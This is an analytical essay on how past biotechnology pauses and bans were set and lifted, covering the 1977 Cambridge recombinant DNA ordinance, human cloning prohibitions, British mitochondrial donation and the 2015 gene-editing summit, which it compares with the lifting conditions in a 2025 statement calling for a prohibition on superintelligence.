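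The board submitted its report on 21 December 1976, and the council received it on 5 January 1977. Vellucci asked for another 90 days and got 30. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work. Wald, who still opposed the research, said that its members had educated themselves and "exercised sober judgement". Because Wald had just lost the argument, his praise is fairly good evidence that the procedure was fair, though it does not show that the verdict was correct.

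Rae Goodell, a communication scholar at MIT, wrote in 1979 of a "Cambridge legend" that exaggerated the facts. Leber, who draws on her work, points out that citizen committees were already common in the city and that the review board lacked the technical expertise of the others. The two scientific camps supplied most of the arguments, as they had inside Harvard, and the universities ran an energetic publicity campaign.

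The board's lack of expertise seems overstated. No member had done research in biology, but the board included a specialist in infectious diseases, a subject that Boyer admitted the molecular biologists at Asilomar knew little about. According to the board's report, the lack of scientists also had an advantage, because the members were free of what they called the "empathy factor", the fear that a ban would cost the universities money or drive good researchers away.

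In Cambridge, both the board that advised the council and the council that took the final decision were made up of laypeople with no professional stake in the answer, whereas Asilomar's organisers had left the judgment to people who mostly wanted to use the technique. Research pauses rarely end this way. The board resembled the citizens' assemblies that some people now propose for AI. The process took seven months, about as long as the scientists' own pause of 1974, but the members had advantages that a larger panel might lack, including one narrow question, a set of national rules to start from, and witnesses who lived or worked nearby.

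### The ordinance of February 1977

On 7 February 1977 the council voted on the board's proposals. Vellucci first moved to ban the research completely and lost. He then joined the other eight councillors in passing the ordinance unanimously, but filed an affidavit to record that he still opposed it.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) turned the NIH guidelines into local law for everyone in the city, including companies, which the guidelines themselves did not bind. It then added several safeguards:

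- Every P3 experiment had to use bacteria and vectors of at least the EK2 grade, a form of *E. coli* so weakened that it rarely survives outside the laboratory.
- Institutions had to write a safety manual, train their staff, and test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They had to try to find out whether the bacteria were surviving in laboratory workers, for example by checking the workers' gut flora, and to report unusual illnesses to the city.
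- Each institution's safety committee needed a technician and an outside member whom the city had approved.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories.

Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratory.

The EK2 rule was the most contentious. Hayes explained that NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3 laboratories, and the board wanted "one more caution" in place if it did. Meselson thought the precautions would have been enough for P4 work. The ordinance nevertheless banned anything NIH considered more hazardous than P3 with EK2, so it lifted only part of the pause. P3 work could resume with weakened bacteria, but the temporary halt on P4 work became a ban with no condition for ending it.

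The council provided for the rules to change. Future NIH amendments would also apply in Cambridge, but the Biohazards Committee had to approve any relaxation of an experiment's containment before it took effect there. The committee could also recommend changes to the city's own conditions. In this respect the ordinance was better designed than the national guidelines, which had no clear procedure for revision.

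### What it cost, and where the research went

David Baltimore, then at MIT, complained to its provost that the Cambridge ordinance forbade experiments that the NIH rules allowed, adding, "We need to be cloning now." Melvin Chalfen, the city's new health commissioner, conceded that as far as he knew no other place in the world had such prohibitions and that many local biologists felt "severely handicapped". He was not very sympathetic, because he thought that if a safe enough organism did not exist, the biologists had a reason to create one.

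Ackermann had steered the ordinance through the council partly because she thought a ban would be futile. Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, quotes her as saying that if scientists couldn't do the work in their laboratories, they would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. Harvard biologists did borrow space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor in New York and further away while they waited for their own laboratory. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert feared that the city's rules would delay an important gene-cloning experiment, so he took it to Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare research centre. A local rule could therefore move an experiment without preventing it. Moving the work is a weak defence if an escaped organism could spread around the world, though it did answer Vellucci's question about why anyone should do this in a crowded city.

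By the time builders finished Harvard's P3 laboratory, NIH had relaxed its guidelines enough that Ptashne could do his experiments in an ordinary laboratory. According to Leber, nobody ever used the new one for P3 work.

Enforcement also weakened. The Biohazards Committee lost members, and in 1979 its chairman warned that it could no longer act. A 1978 ordinance had also repealed the recombinant DNA rules by mistake. The error came to light in 1980, when Biogen, a new company that Gilbert had helped to found, asked about opening a laboratory in the city. The council recalled the review board, this time to look at manufacturing, and in April 1981 passed a revised ordinance that covered large-scale commercial work by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against.

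Biogen chose Cambridge mainly to be near Harvard and MIT, although one of its investors had suggested going elsewhere. Scheffler found a second reason in internal documents: in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", while the surrounding towns were still uncertain. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, met angry residents in neighbouring Somerville, which had no ordinance, and then in Boston, before it settled in Cambridge in 1982. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict ordinance unexpectedly helped to anchor the biotechnology industry in the city. The two universities might have drawn the companies there under almost any rules, and the industry also grew quickly in California, where firms looked for towns that would leave them alone. Still, the review board did not drive the field out of Cambridge.

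## Human reproductive cloning and the two-part condition of 2002

The pauses of the 1970s ended within months, partly because scientists were impatient to resume work. Few scientists have ever wanted to clone a person, and most of the restrictions governments introduced after 1997 lasted much longer. In 2002 a panel of the US National Academies recommended a ban on human cloning and set two conditions for reopening the question, one scientific and one social. The panel's wording is closer to that of the superintelligence statement than anything in the 1974 letter is.

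Cloning begins with nuclear transplantation. A researcher removes an egg's nucleus, which holds the chromosomes, and replaces it with the nucleus of an adult's body cell. If the egg starts dividing, it can form a blastocyst, a ball of 64 to 200 cells, within days. In reproductive cloning, a doctor places the blastocyst in a uterus, where it might develop into a child with the same nuclear genes as the adult. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists take cells from the blastocyst after four or five days and grow stem cells, which might one day replace a patient's diseased tissue. The difference is whether anyone transfers the embryo to a woman. Peter Mills, who worked on the Nuffield Council's gene-editing reports, points out in *Three Venues for Discussing Human Gene Editing*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the two are embryologically indistinguishable.

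### The first restrictions

In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. In March President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning human beings, asked private laboratories to observe the same limit, and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission three months to report. *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997) concluded that the physical danger to a child justified a prohibition for the time being. The commission left open whether society should allow cloning if it became safe, and wrote that on this question "time is an ally".

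The commission therefore wanted a federal law that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Before then, an oversight body would report on the technology and on the ethical and social issues. In *Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*, Clinton (1997) promised Congress another look after five years, with a report from the commission six months earlier. The campaign group RAFI, now the ETC Group, objected that "a five year ban is no ban at all" and expected the ban to run out at about the time cloning became commercially attractive.

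Congress never passed the bill, or any other ban on cloning. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a history by opponents of all human cloning, attributes the deadlock to disagreement over research cloning. The House voted 265 to 162 in 2001 to ban the creation of any cloned human embryo, and passed the ban again in 2003, but the Senate took no action. In 2007 the House voted 213 to 204 against a bill to ban putting cloned embryos into a uterus, and many of the bill's opponents wanted a wider ban.

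Other countries acted sooner. Israel passed a temporary ban in 1999. Britain banned reproductive cloning in December 2001 but continued to allow research cloning, Seppa reported in Science News. Canada outlawed both in 2004.

### What the Academies recommended

The Academies' panel had a narrower task than the 1997 commission. *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (National Research Council, 2002) assessed only the science and medicine, and left it to others to decide whether cloning would be acceptable if it became safe. The panel's witnesses included three people from organisations that had announced plans to clone humans.

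By then researchers had cloned sheep, mice, pigs, goats and cattle. Only a small percentage of attempts succeeded, and many clones died late in pregnancy or were born with serious defects. The panel thought this was most likely because the egg failed to reset the adult nucleus to an embryonic state, or because of errors in imprinting, the chemical marking of genes according to which parent they came from. The would-be cloners replied that one important gene was imprinted in mice but not in humans, and that they could test for errors at up to 30 places on the DNA. The panel answered that humans might have as many as 100 imprinted genes, that many of the tests needed did not exist, and that some defects would appear too late in pregnancy for screening to help.

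The panel unanimously supported a "legally enforceable ban" on placing a cloned human blastocyst in a uterus. It called for a review of the scientific and medical considerations within five years, and said the ban should be "reconsidered only if at least two conditions are met". First, a new scientific and medical review would have to find the procedures "likely to be safe and effective". Second, "a broad national dialogue on the societal, religious, and ethical issues" would have to suggest that reconsideration was warranted. The panel wanted research cloning to continue.

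It preferred a law to a voluntary moratorium because private fertility clinics had much of the necessary technology and lay outside federal regulation. It also spelled out what proof of safety would involve:

- Cloned animals, including monkeys or other primates, would have to show no more abnormalities than children conceived through existing fertility treatment. Otherwise researchers would have to demonstrate that humans were less prone to cloning defects.
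- Researchers would need a way to show that a cloned human embryo was normal before anyone implanted it.
- Doctors would need methods of monitoring embryos and fetuses for defects caused by cloning.

This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to clone, as Krimsky thought the organisers of Asilomar should have done with recombinant DNA.

### The wording of 2002 and 2025

Both texts set a scientific condition and a social one, as a 2015 summit on gene editing did, but the two texts differ in almost every clause.

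| Clause | Cloning panel, 2002 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Placing a cloned human blastocyst in a uterus | Developing superintelligence |
| Kind of halt | Legal ban with substantial penalties | "Prohibition", with no details |
| Scientific condition | A new review finds the procedures "likely to be safe and effective" | "Broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" |
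| Social condition | A "broad national dialogue" suggests that reconsideration is warranted | "Strong public buy-in" |
| Result if both are met | The country reconsiders the ban | Governments may lift the prohibition |
| First review | Within five years | No date |

The scientific condition of 2002 is easier to check than the consensus required in 2025. A committee can review the evidence and publish a finding, but no one issues a consensus, so people can keep disputing whether it exists. The panel also asked only whether a procedure was *likely* to be safe, whereas the 2025 condition requires a consensus that superintelligence "will" be developed safely. A cloning review could draw on animal experiments, while a superintelligence review would have to use weaker AI systems instead.

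The social conditions are about equally vague. The panel did not explain how anyone would tell what a national dialogue "suggests". Public buy-in could exist without any discussion, but the panel required one, with a committee to publish regular updates on the science and seek out the people concerned.

The most important difference is probably that meeting the two conditions of 2002 would only have reopened the question. Lawmakers could still have kept the ban, so a mistaken review would have done limited damage. The 2025 statement doesn't oblige anyone to end the halt either, but it has no later stage for weighing the whole case again.

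### Whether the review took place

The five-year review apparently did not take place in the United States. The panel wanted Congress to write it into the ban, and Congress passed no ban. The New Atlantis, which follows American policy to 2015, describes bills, vetoes and funding rules but no such review. The President's Council on Bioethics did discuss cloning at length, and in July 2002, as PBS (2002) reported, it backed a complete ban on reproductive cloning for both scientific and ethical reasons. That was only six months after the panel's report, too soon for new evidence. Better animal experiments would not have answered the council's ethical objections anyway. The wider national argument was largely about destroying embryos in research, which was hardly the dialogue the panel had in mind.

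Israel came much closer to what the panel wanted. The Knesset's *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention (Human Cloning and Genetic Manipulation of Reproductive Cells)* (1999) makes cloning a person punishable by up to four years in prison, but the ban expires unless the Knesset renews it. A national ethics committee for medical experiments must monitor developments in the science, ethics and law, report every year, and advise the health minister on the prohibitions. The Knesset renewed the law in 2004, 2009, 2016 and 2020.

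In 2009 Israeli legislators considered making the cloning ban permanent. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anti-cloning law renewed for 7 years*, scientists persuaded them that a permanent ban would deter even research on cloning for other purposes, because researchers would fear having to stop midway. Nearly three years after the 2020 renewal, the advisory committee recommended extending the ban for another five years. The explanatory notes to the Government of Israel's *הצעת חוק איסור התערבות גנטית (שיבוט אדם ושינוי גנטי בתאי רבייה)* (2024), a bill to extend the ban to May 2029, reported no breakthrough that would make cloning a whole person safe or ethical, but added that a method not yet known might emerge within four or five years. The bill also covered cells other than eggs and sperm, because the committee had noticed that scientists might one day get around the ban by creating a genetically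 modified person without using either.

These reviews look genuine, though the answer on cloning may never have been in much doubt. Meir Sheetrit, who chaired the parliamentary committee in 2009, thought that making people by cloning would be wrong even if it became safe. He also complained that the government had submitted the renewal late, as it had five years earlier, and that anyone who tried to clone a person in the gap would have gone unpunished. The American panel's design avoided such a gap because its ban would have stayed in force if nobody acted, but this also meant the ban could have continued without a review. A law could make the review compulsory and keep the ban in force until parliament votes to end it.

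### Why the United Nations produced only a declaration

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding treaty against reproductive cloning that would leave research cloning for later. Both countries banned research cloning at home, but they judged that a treaty against it could not win general agreement. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* describes how this plan failed. The United States, Spain and the Vatican wanted to ban both kinds of cloning, and by autumn 2002 about 40 countries supported them, enough to block a consensus. Members of the German parliament disliked a treaty that seemed to approve research cloning indirectly, and early in 2003 parliament told the German delegation to change its position. Belgium and other supporters of research cloning also hardened their position and proposed language that would explicitly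 allow it.

By November 2003 the supporters of a total ban had the votes to open negotiations on their terms. Iran, which then chaired the group of Islamic countries, moved to postpone the matter until 2005 and won by 80 votes to 79. *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (Arsanjani, 2006), a UN lawyer's account, notes that some supporters of a narrow ban expected states to grow less hostile to stem-cell research as they learned more about it. Supporters of a total ban were unenthusiastic about further scientific briefings for that reason. More expert evidence was unlikely to settle the dispute, because both sides already agreed on banning reproductive cloning and differed over the moral status of an embryo.

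In late 2004 Italy proposed a declaration instead of a treaty. When the legal committee voted on it in February 2005, Belgium offered an amendment to prohibit reproductive cloning outright and other cloning only where it offended human dignity. The amendment failed by 52 votes to 55, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit every form of human cloning "inasmuch as" these forms are incompatible with human dignity and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because" or "to the extent that", so a government could read the sentence as a total ban or as permission to judge for itself which forms to prohibit. The French and Spanish texts that Arsanjani quotes are closer to the second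 meaning.

Canada and Norway, which banned both reproductive and research cloning at home, voted against the UN's non-binding declaration on human cloning. Canada's delegate thought the committee vote had entrenched the divisions, and Norway's saw no merit in a non-binding text. Britain, China and Japan announced that they would not change their policies on research cloning. Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005) observed that the states seeking a total ban always had more votes than their opponents but never a broad consensus. Singapore's delegate complained that those states had "hijacked" a concern everyone shared.

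The effort failed despite agreement that nobody should clone a child. Scientists who proposed a moratorium on heritable editing in 2019 saw that failure as a warning about treaties. States that agree about the danger of superintelligence could similarly disagree about the AI research that leads up to it.

### Why nobody has cloned a child

*Почему ученые до сих пор не клонировали человека* (2026), a popular-science article on Hi-News.ru, reports that no human has officially been cloned yet. Embryologists have occasionally claimed otherwise, but Mills recalls that their claims "always melted away before demands for proof". Prohibition, technical difficulty and low demand could each explain the lack of a confirmed case.

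The law cannot be the main reason everywhere. By 2013, some 60 countries had banned reproductive cloning (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013), but the United States had no federal ban, and more than half the states had no cloning law. One of these was Oregon, where Shoukhrat Mitalipov's laboratory carried out the first successful human cloning experiments, for research, in 2013. Nobody there is known to have tried for a pregnancy. American doctors were not entirely free to try, because the Food and Drug Administration had asserted in a 1998 letter that they needed its permission and that it would refuse. But it sent the letter only to research review boards and did nothing further. An American ban might not have stopped the three organisations that testified in 2001, because they had private money and the National Research Council expected them to work outside the United States.

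Technical difficulty explains their failure better. The panel estimated that one attempt at a human clone might need eggs from scores of women. In 2010, Mitalipov's group failed to bring a cloned monkey to birth, and its best pregnancy ended after 81 days. In January 2018, after many failures, researchers in Shanghai reported two live macaques cloned from fetal cells. But difficulty doesn't fully explain why the most capable laboratories never tried, since other fertility treatments also began with low success rates.

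Mills thinks the restraint held "if only because" it is hard to imagine why anyone would want to clone a person, whereas embryo editing could avoid disease. Low demand seems to be mostly the right explanation, but there was some demand. The 1997 commission mentioned "some arguably compelling cases" for cloning, a physicist had proposed a cloning-based fertility clinic, and the three organisations had publicly announced their plans. If the procedure had been easy, one determined doctor and one patient could have been enough to break the restraint.

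The most plausible explanation combines the last two. The people who wanted to clone a child lacked the skill, and capable researchers saw little reason to take the risk. With few prospective customers, no industry developed to make the procedure safer. Laws and professional disapproval probably added to this by making an attempt ruinous for a respectable scientist, but their effect is hard to measure because the same revulsion produced both the laws and the lack of demand. Cloning is therefore weak evidence that a ban would restrain the development of superintelligence, which well-funded companies with capable researchers openly want to build.

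## How the United Kingdom lifted its prohibition on mitochondrial donation

Unlike human cloning, mitochondrial donation had families who wanted it and a capable laboratory ready to provide it. British law prohibited its use in treatment until 2015, when Parliament lifted the ban after four years of expert reviews and public consultation. Doctors have since published results, which can be compared with what the government had promised.

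### What the technique changes

A cell holds many copies of mitochondrial DNA, and faulty copies can cause blindness, heart disease or death in childhood. How ill a person becomes depends largely on the proportion of faulty copies. A woman with both healthy and faulty copies can often use preimplantation genetic testing (PGT), in which doctors test several IVF embryos and transfer one with a low proportion of faulty copies. Testing cannot help a woman whose copies are all faulty, because all her embryos will inherit the fault.

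The Department of Health's consultation paper *Mitochondrial Donation* (2014) describes two methods that might help a woman avoid passing on mitochondrial disease. In maternal spindle transfer, an embryologist moves the chromosomes from the mother's unfertilised egg into a donor's egg whose own chromosomes have been removed, then fertilises it. In pronuclear transfer, the embryologist fertilises the mother's egg first, then moves its two pronuclei, the packets of DNA from the egg and the sperm, into a donor's fertilised egg before the pronuclei merge.

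Either way, the child gets nuclear DNA from the parents and 37 unedited mitochondrial genes from the donor. Humans have 20,000 to 30,000 genes in total. Only daughters can pass the donor's genes on to their children. A few of the mother's mitochondria are carried over with the nucleus, so the child may still inherit some faulty ones.

### A promise of safety and three reviews

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 let clinics use only "permitted" eggs and embryos, meaning those with unaltered nuclear and mitochondrial DNA. In 2008 Parliament amended the Act so that ministers could make one exception by regulation, for a process designed to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. When several organisations opposed this, the government assured them that it would not use the power until the techniques were considered "effective and safe for use in treatment".

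That assurance was the lifting condition. It did not specify who would do the considering, and it did not mention public agreement.

In November 2010, researchers asked the government to use the power. Ministers referred the question of safety to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics, and it convened an expert panel. *Research into Policy* (Craven, Herbert and colleagues, 2015), a history by the Newcastle team that wanted to offer the treatment, says the panel reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The panel considered some encouraging results, including healthy monkeys born after spindle transfer. Each time, it found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe but recommended more experiments.

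Finding no evidence of danger is weaker than finding that something is safe, especially when nobody has monitored a treated child. The panel had also called some of the outstanding experiments "critical", but according to an HFEA briefing note that it endorsed, researchers could do them before or after Parliament approved the regulations. In the Commons debate, which Parallel Parliament (2015) reproduces, the Labour MP Robert Flello objected that the safety tests were not yet complete, written up or peer reviewed. Jane Ellison, the health minister, answered that some things "can only be known when we take the next step".

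On a strict reading, the condition was probably unmet when Parliament voted. Parliament could vote on incomplete evidence because the regulator, the HFEA, still had to be satisfied before anyone could treat a patient. The HFEA commissioned a fourth review, which came out in 2016. As BioNews' *Mitochondrial donation* recounts, it recommended the treatment as a way to reduce risk, and only for women whom embryo testing would not suit.

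### Five ways of asking the public

Ministers also sought the public's views, although the 2008 assurance did not require this. In 2012 they asked the HFEA to run a public dialogue. Sciencewise, a programme that promotes such exercises in government, helped to fund it. *Public dialogue* (Humphris-Bach, 2015), an account by a member of Sciencewise, describes the exercise's five parts.

| Method | Participants | Response |
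|---|---|---|
| Deliberative workshops | 30 people, who met twice | Largely in favour, with strict regulation |
| Face-to-face survey | Almost 1,000 people, chosen by demographic quotas | Over half "very" or "fairly" positive |
| Open meetings | 53 people in London, 39 in Manchester | Strong feeling at one meeting that there was a duty to offer the techniques |
| Patient focus group | 6 people affected by the disease | Families should have the choice |
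| Open questionnaire | 1,836 responses | More opponents than supporters |

The HFEA advised the government that there was "general support", provided the techniques were safe enough and properly regulated. Its chair, Lisa Jardine, called the support "broad". The HFEA gave the questionnaire less weight because anyone could answer it, so the answers could not represent the wider population.

*Broad Public Support for "3-Parent Babies" and Crossing the Human Germline?* (Cussins and Shanks, 2013) accused the HFEA of misrepresenting its own data. Cussins and Shanks wrote for the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable modification, and claimed that most respondents to the questionnaire had rejected both techniques. By their own figures, 502 of the 1,235 people who answered the main question (41 per cent) rejected both techniques, while 349 accepted both and another 106 accepted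 them with caveats (37 per cent together). The rest were unclear, so neither side had a majority. The HFEA also received 503 letters and emails that did not follow the questionnaire, about 300 of them opposed. Even if all the other letter writers were supporters, opponents led by roughly 800 to 660 overall, so the official description, "slightly more people opposing than supporting", seems too mild.

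The HFEA was still right that volunteers are a poor guide to national opinion, since people with strong objections have more reason to write in. The other methods had weaknesses too. Most people in the survey probably knew little about the subject, and the interviewers asked general questions about medical research before what the HFEA called "the more ethically challenging subjects". Cussins and Shanks think this order encouraged favourable answers. The workshop participants learned much more, but there were only 30 of them. After one study worried earlier groups, the organisers stopped mentioning it to later ones, saying it was only tangentially relevant. The HFEA admitted in its report that some participants' trust in the techniques' safety was "relatively fragile, and easily disrupted by new information".

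The Center for Genetics and Society's *Majority of UK Women Oppose Legalizing the Creation of "3-Person Embryos"* reported a contrary result from a separate poll, which the market research firm ComRes carried out for the Christian charity CARE. The wording of the questions may have influenced this result, as it may have in the HFEA's survey.

Most people who heard the case in detail probably accepted the treatment, but their support depended on the science. BioEdge's *Three-parent children in UK possible after HFEA report* quotes Jardine as saying that people with worries about safety "trust the scientific experts and the regulator" to know when to offer it. Many people had in effect handed the decision back to the experts, so public approval was not much of an independent check. The way people were consulted could also change the answer, which is a problem for any condition as loose as the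 "strong public buy-in" of 2025.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics had meanwhile held its own six-month inquiry. It concluded in June 2012 that families could ethically use the techniques if research adequately proved them "acceptably safe and effective". In June 2013 the government announced that it would go ahead.

### The regulations and the votes

The Department of Health published draft regulations in February 2014 and consulted again, but only about details. It told respondents that it was no longer asking whether to allow the treatment.

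The draft regulations covered only the two methods already under review, and any new method would need new regulations and another vote. For each patient, the HFEA would have to find a particular risk that her eggs or embryos carried a mitochondrial abnormality, and a significant risk that a person with that abnormality would become seriously ill or disabled. Clinics would need specific authorisation on top of their ordinary licence. The donor would have roughly the status of an organ donor, and at 16 a child could learn some non-identifying facts about her. The department called long-term study of the children essential but thought it unacceptable to make participation a condition of treatment.

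The government laid the final regulations before Parliament on 17 December 2014. MPs debated them on 3 February 2015, in a debate limited to 90 minutes. Peter Bone, a Conservative, suggested withdrawing the motion and returning the following week with more time. Parliament had already held three debates on the subject, and members had asked more than 200 questions about it. Craven and colleagues count 17 years of discussion, starting with an official report in 1998, so it is hard to argue that ministers rushed the law through.

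The dispute over whether the treatment counted as genetic modification was more serious. Ellison denied that it did, telling MPs that there was no universally agreed definition and that the government's working definition covered only changes to nuclear DNA. Fiona Bruce, another Conservative, asked whether the HFEA had been wrong to write that pronuclear transfer "involves genetically modifying a human embryo". Ellison did not answer directly and referred her to earlier parliamentary answers. A year before the debate, Ellison's department had conceded that the treatment would be "a form of germ line modification". Cussins and Lowthorp (2018) argue in *Germline Modification and Policymaking* that the government adopted the narrow definition to make the change look uncontroversial. That is plausible, though opponents explained the objection to MPs before the vote.

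The Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 (UK Parliament, *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation*, 2015). Three weeks later in the Lords, Lord Deben tried to block them until a joint committee had examined the matter. His motion cited doubts about safety and compliance with British and European law. Peers rejected it by 280 votes to 48 (UK Parliament, *Lords discusses mitochondrial donation*, 2015). Ellison signed the regulations on 4 March.

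### The results published in 2025

The HFEA approved clinical use in December 2016, and a National Health Service programme in Newcastle opened the next year. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the regulator had granted all 32 of the applications it had decided, with four more pending. The clinic had already screened 196 referrals and sent many of the women towards embryo testing or other options, so these approvals do not show that the HFEA was lenient.

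A companion paper, *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, gives the success rates. Eight of the 22 women who started treatment for pronuclear transfer became pregnant (36 per cent), as did 16 of the 39 who had embryo testing (41 per cent). Doctors had assigned the women to treatments according to their proportion of faulty DNA, so the two rates are only roughly comparable. Of the eight women who became pregnant through pronuclear transfer, seven had given birth to a total of eight children, including identical twins, and one was still pregnant.

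Five of the children had no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA at birth. The other three had 5, 12 and 16 per cent in their blood, and slightly more in their urine. McFarland and colleagues consider all these levels too low to cause disease, but they could sample only accessible tissues and do not know whether these represent the rest of the body.

All eight children were healthy at birth and were developing normally. One later had high blood fats and an abnormal heart rhythm, which doctors treated successfully. Another had a form of infant epilepsy that stopped after three months without treatment. The doctors could not tell whether the procedure had caused either problem, since ordinary IVF and the mothers' own illnesses can also affect a child's health. Eight children are too few to reveal an uncommon harm and too young to reveal one that appears in adulthood.

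These results fit the cautious advice of 2016 better than the promise of 2008. In Newcastle Hospitals' *Eight babies born mitochondrial donation treatment*, Mary Herbert, who led the companion study, calls mitochondrial donation a risk-reduction treatment because some faulty mitochondria carry over from the mother. Costa-Borges and Wells (2026), in *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies*, find that recent data still leave it uncertain how reliably the treatment prevents disease. Newcastle researchers had also initially estimated that the techniques would spare about ten children a year from serious disease, but eight births took about eight years.

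### Whether Britain broke an international understanding

Supporters regard the process as a model. The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity that funded the Newcastle research, told a parliamentary committee that the HFEA and the government had been "exemplary" in consulting the public. Shortly before the vote, a group that included the biologists John Sulston and Paul Nurse wrote to The Times that MPs should ask whether there were grounds to stop affected families from having the treatment, rather than whether the MPs themselves would want it.

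Baylis, by contrast, wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that scientists around the world had agreed that nobody should start a pregnancy with a genetically manipulated embryo, but that British scientists then "broke ranks" and pressed their government to change the law. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society had made a similar complaint in 2013, when she counted more than 40 countries with laws against changing the genes that people pass on.

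Britain was the first country to legalise any heritable genetic change. But it had never signed the Oviedo Convention, so Article 13 did not bind it, and there was no international body to ask for permission. British voters could at least remove the MPs who took the decision. People in other countries had no say, even though children born through mitochondrial donation and their descendants may live anywhere.

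Cussins and Lowthorp make the better objection that Britain originally banned germline modification because of its possible social and ethical consequences, not because the available methods were poor. If so, proof of safety could not have been enough to justify lifting the ban. The public dialogue and the free debate in Parliament partly answer this objection, since both dealt with ethics at length. But they took place after the 2008 assurance had made safety and effectiveness the official test.

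### Births outside any such process

The first known birth from using these techniques to avoid mitochondrial disease took place in Mexico in April 2016, before the HFEA had approved any treatment. According to Baylis, a New York fertility clinic created the embryo, and the transfer took place in Mexico to avoid breaking US federal law. Researchers in China had tried pronuclear transfer more than a decade earlier. Flello told the Commons that the woman treated conceived triplets, none of whom survived, and that the Chinese government then outlawed the technique.

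Most later births abroad followed the use of mitochondrial donation to treat infertility, which British law does not allow as a reason for the procedure. A clinic in Kyiv used pronuclear transfer for this purpose in 2017, and Scientific American's *First U.K. Children Are Born Using DNA from Three 'Parents'* reports births after infertility treatment in Greece as well. Australia followed the British approach and in 2022 became the second country to approve mitochondrial donation.

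There is little evidence that the technique helps infertile women. ScienceNet's *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (2026), a Chinese summary of an investigation by the journal Nature, describes two small studies without control groups. One recorded six births among 25 women, and the other recorded one among 30. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Controversial ‘3-Parent Baby’ Fertility Technique Fails to Deliver for Older Women* (2019) reports that doctors at a Ukrainian clinic concluded that the procedure did not improve the chances of women aged 37 and over.

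Clinics in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine still offer mitochondrial donation to "rejuvenate" older women's eggs, for more than £5,000 per embryo transfer, according to BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation*. A British fertility counsellor told BioNews that more patients were asking about it, believing it resembled a routine IVF procedure. Herbert, who now leads a clinical trial in Australia, says it is fundamentally wrong to sell such expensive treatment without supporting data. In one experiment, mice that carried two kinds of mitochondrial DNA seemed healthy at birth but developed heart and muscle problems as they aged. Nobody knows whether the same could happen in people, and doctors fear that many children conceived at these clinics are growing up without long-term monitoring.

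## The "broad societal consensus" clause of 2015 and its reinterpretation

The British Parliament lifted its ban on mitochondrial donation by an ordinary majority. Later in 2015, an international committee proposed a harder test for editing the genes of embryos that included "broad societal consensus". By the end of 2018, the scientific academies behind that committee no longer required it. Yet prominent scientists quoted the phrase that same winter to criticize He Jiankui, who had just announced the birth of gene-edited twins.

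In April 2015, researchers at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou reported using CRISPR on human embryos that could not have developed into children. Baylis (2017), in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus*, recalls that their paper prompted the US National Academy of Sciences to call an international summit. The academy co-hosted the three-day meeting in Washington that December with the US National Academy of Medicine, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society. David Baltimore chaired its twelve organisers, who included Baylis; Paul Berg, his colleague from Asilomar forty years earlier; Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing; and Eric Lander, who headed the Broad Institute, a genomics centre in Massachusetts.

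### What the organisers wrote

The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) gives the organisers' closing statement. They supported laboratory research on embryos and thought existing regulation could handle somatic editing. But they said it would be "irresponsible" to use germline editing clinically "unless and until" two conditions were met. The first was that "the relevant safety and efficacy issues have been resolved", with risks, benefits and alternatives properly weighed. The second was that "there is broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". A footnote defines clinical use to include research on patients, so the conditions applied even to the first trial.

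The organisers also concluded that nobody had met the conditions. Their reasons were that researchers had not explored the safety issues adequately, few cases offered a compelling benefit, and many countries banned germline modification. Only the last reason bears on societal consensus. The organisers seem to have treated national laws as a rough sign of what societies thought appropriate, and outsiders can at least check those laws. But a legislature may keep a ban for many reasons, and the organisers did not suggest that repealing the bans would be enough.

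They wanted the question revisited "on a regular basis" as the science advanced and social attitudes changed, but they did not say how often or by whom. They asked the four academies to create an ongoing international forum to discuss possible uses, inform policymakers, make recommendations and promote coordination between countries. Its members were to include people with disabilities, patients and their families, faith leaders, industry representatives and members of the general public. According to Baylis, in *Human germline genome editing*, the academies' presidents replied that they stood "ready to establish a continuing forum". Nobody proposed giving the forum the power to declare that a consensus existed.

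The organisers did not define "broad societal consensus". They acknowledged that each nation has authority to regulate what happens within its borders, but added that "the human genome is shared among all nations", so the relevant society could be a single country or the whole world. They also did not say how much dissent a consensus could include. The words "proposed application" suggest that each use would need its own consensus, so agreement on preventing Huntington's disease, for example, would not cover preventing deafness.

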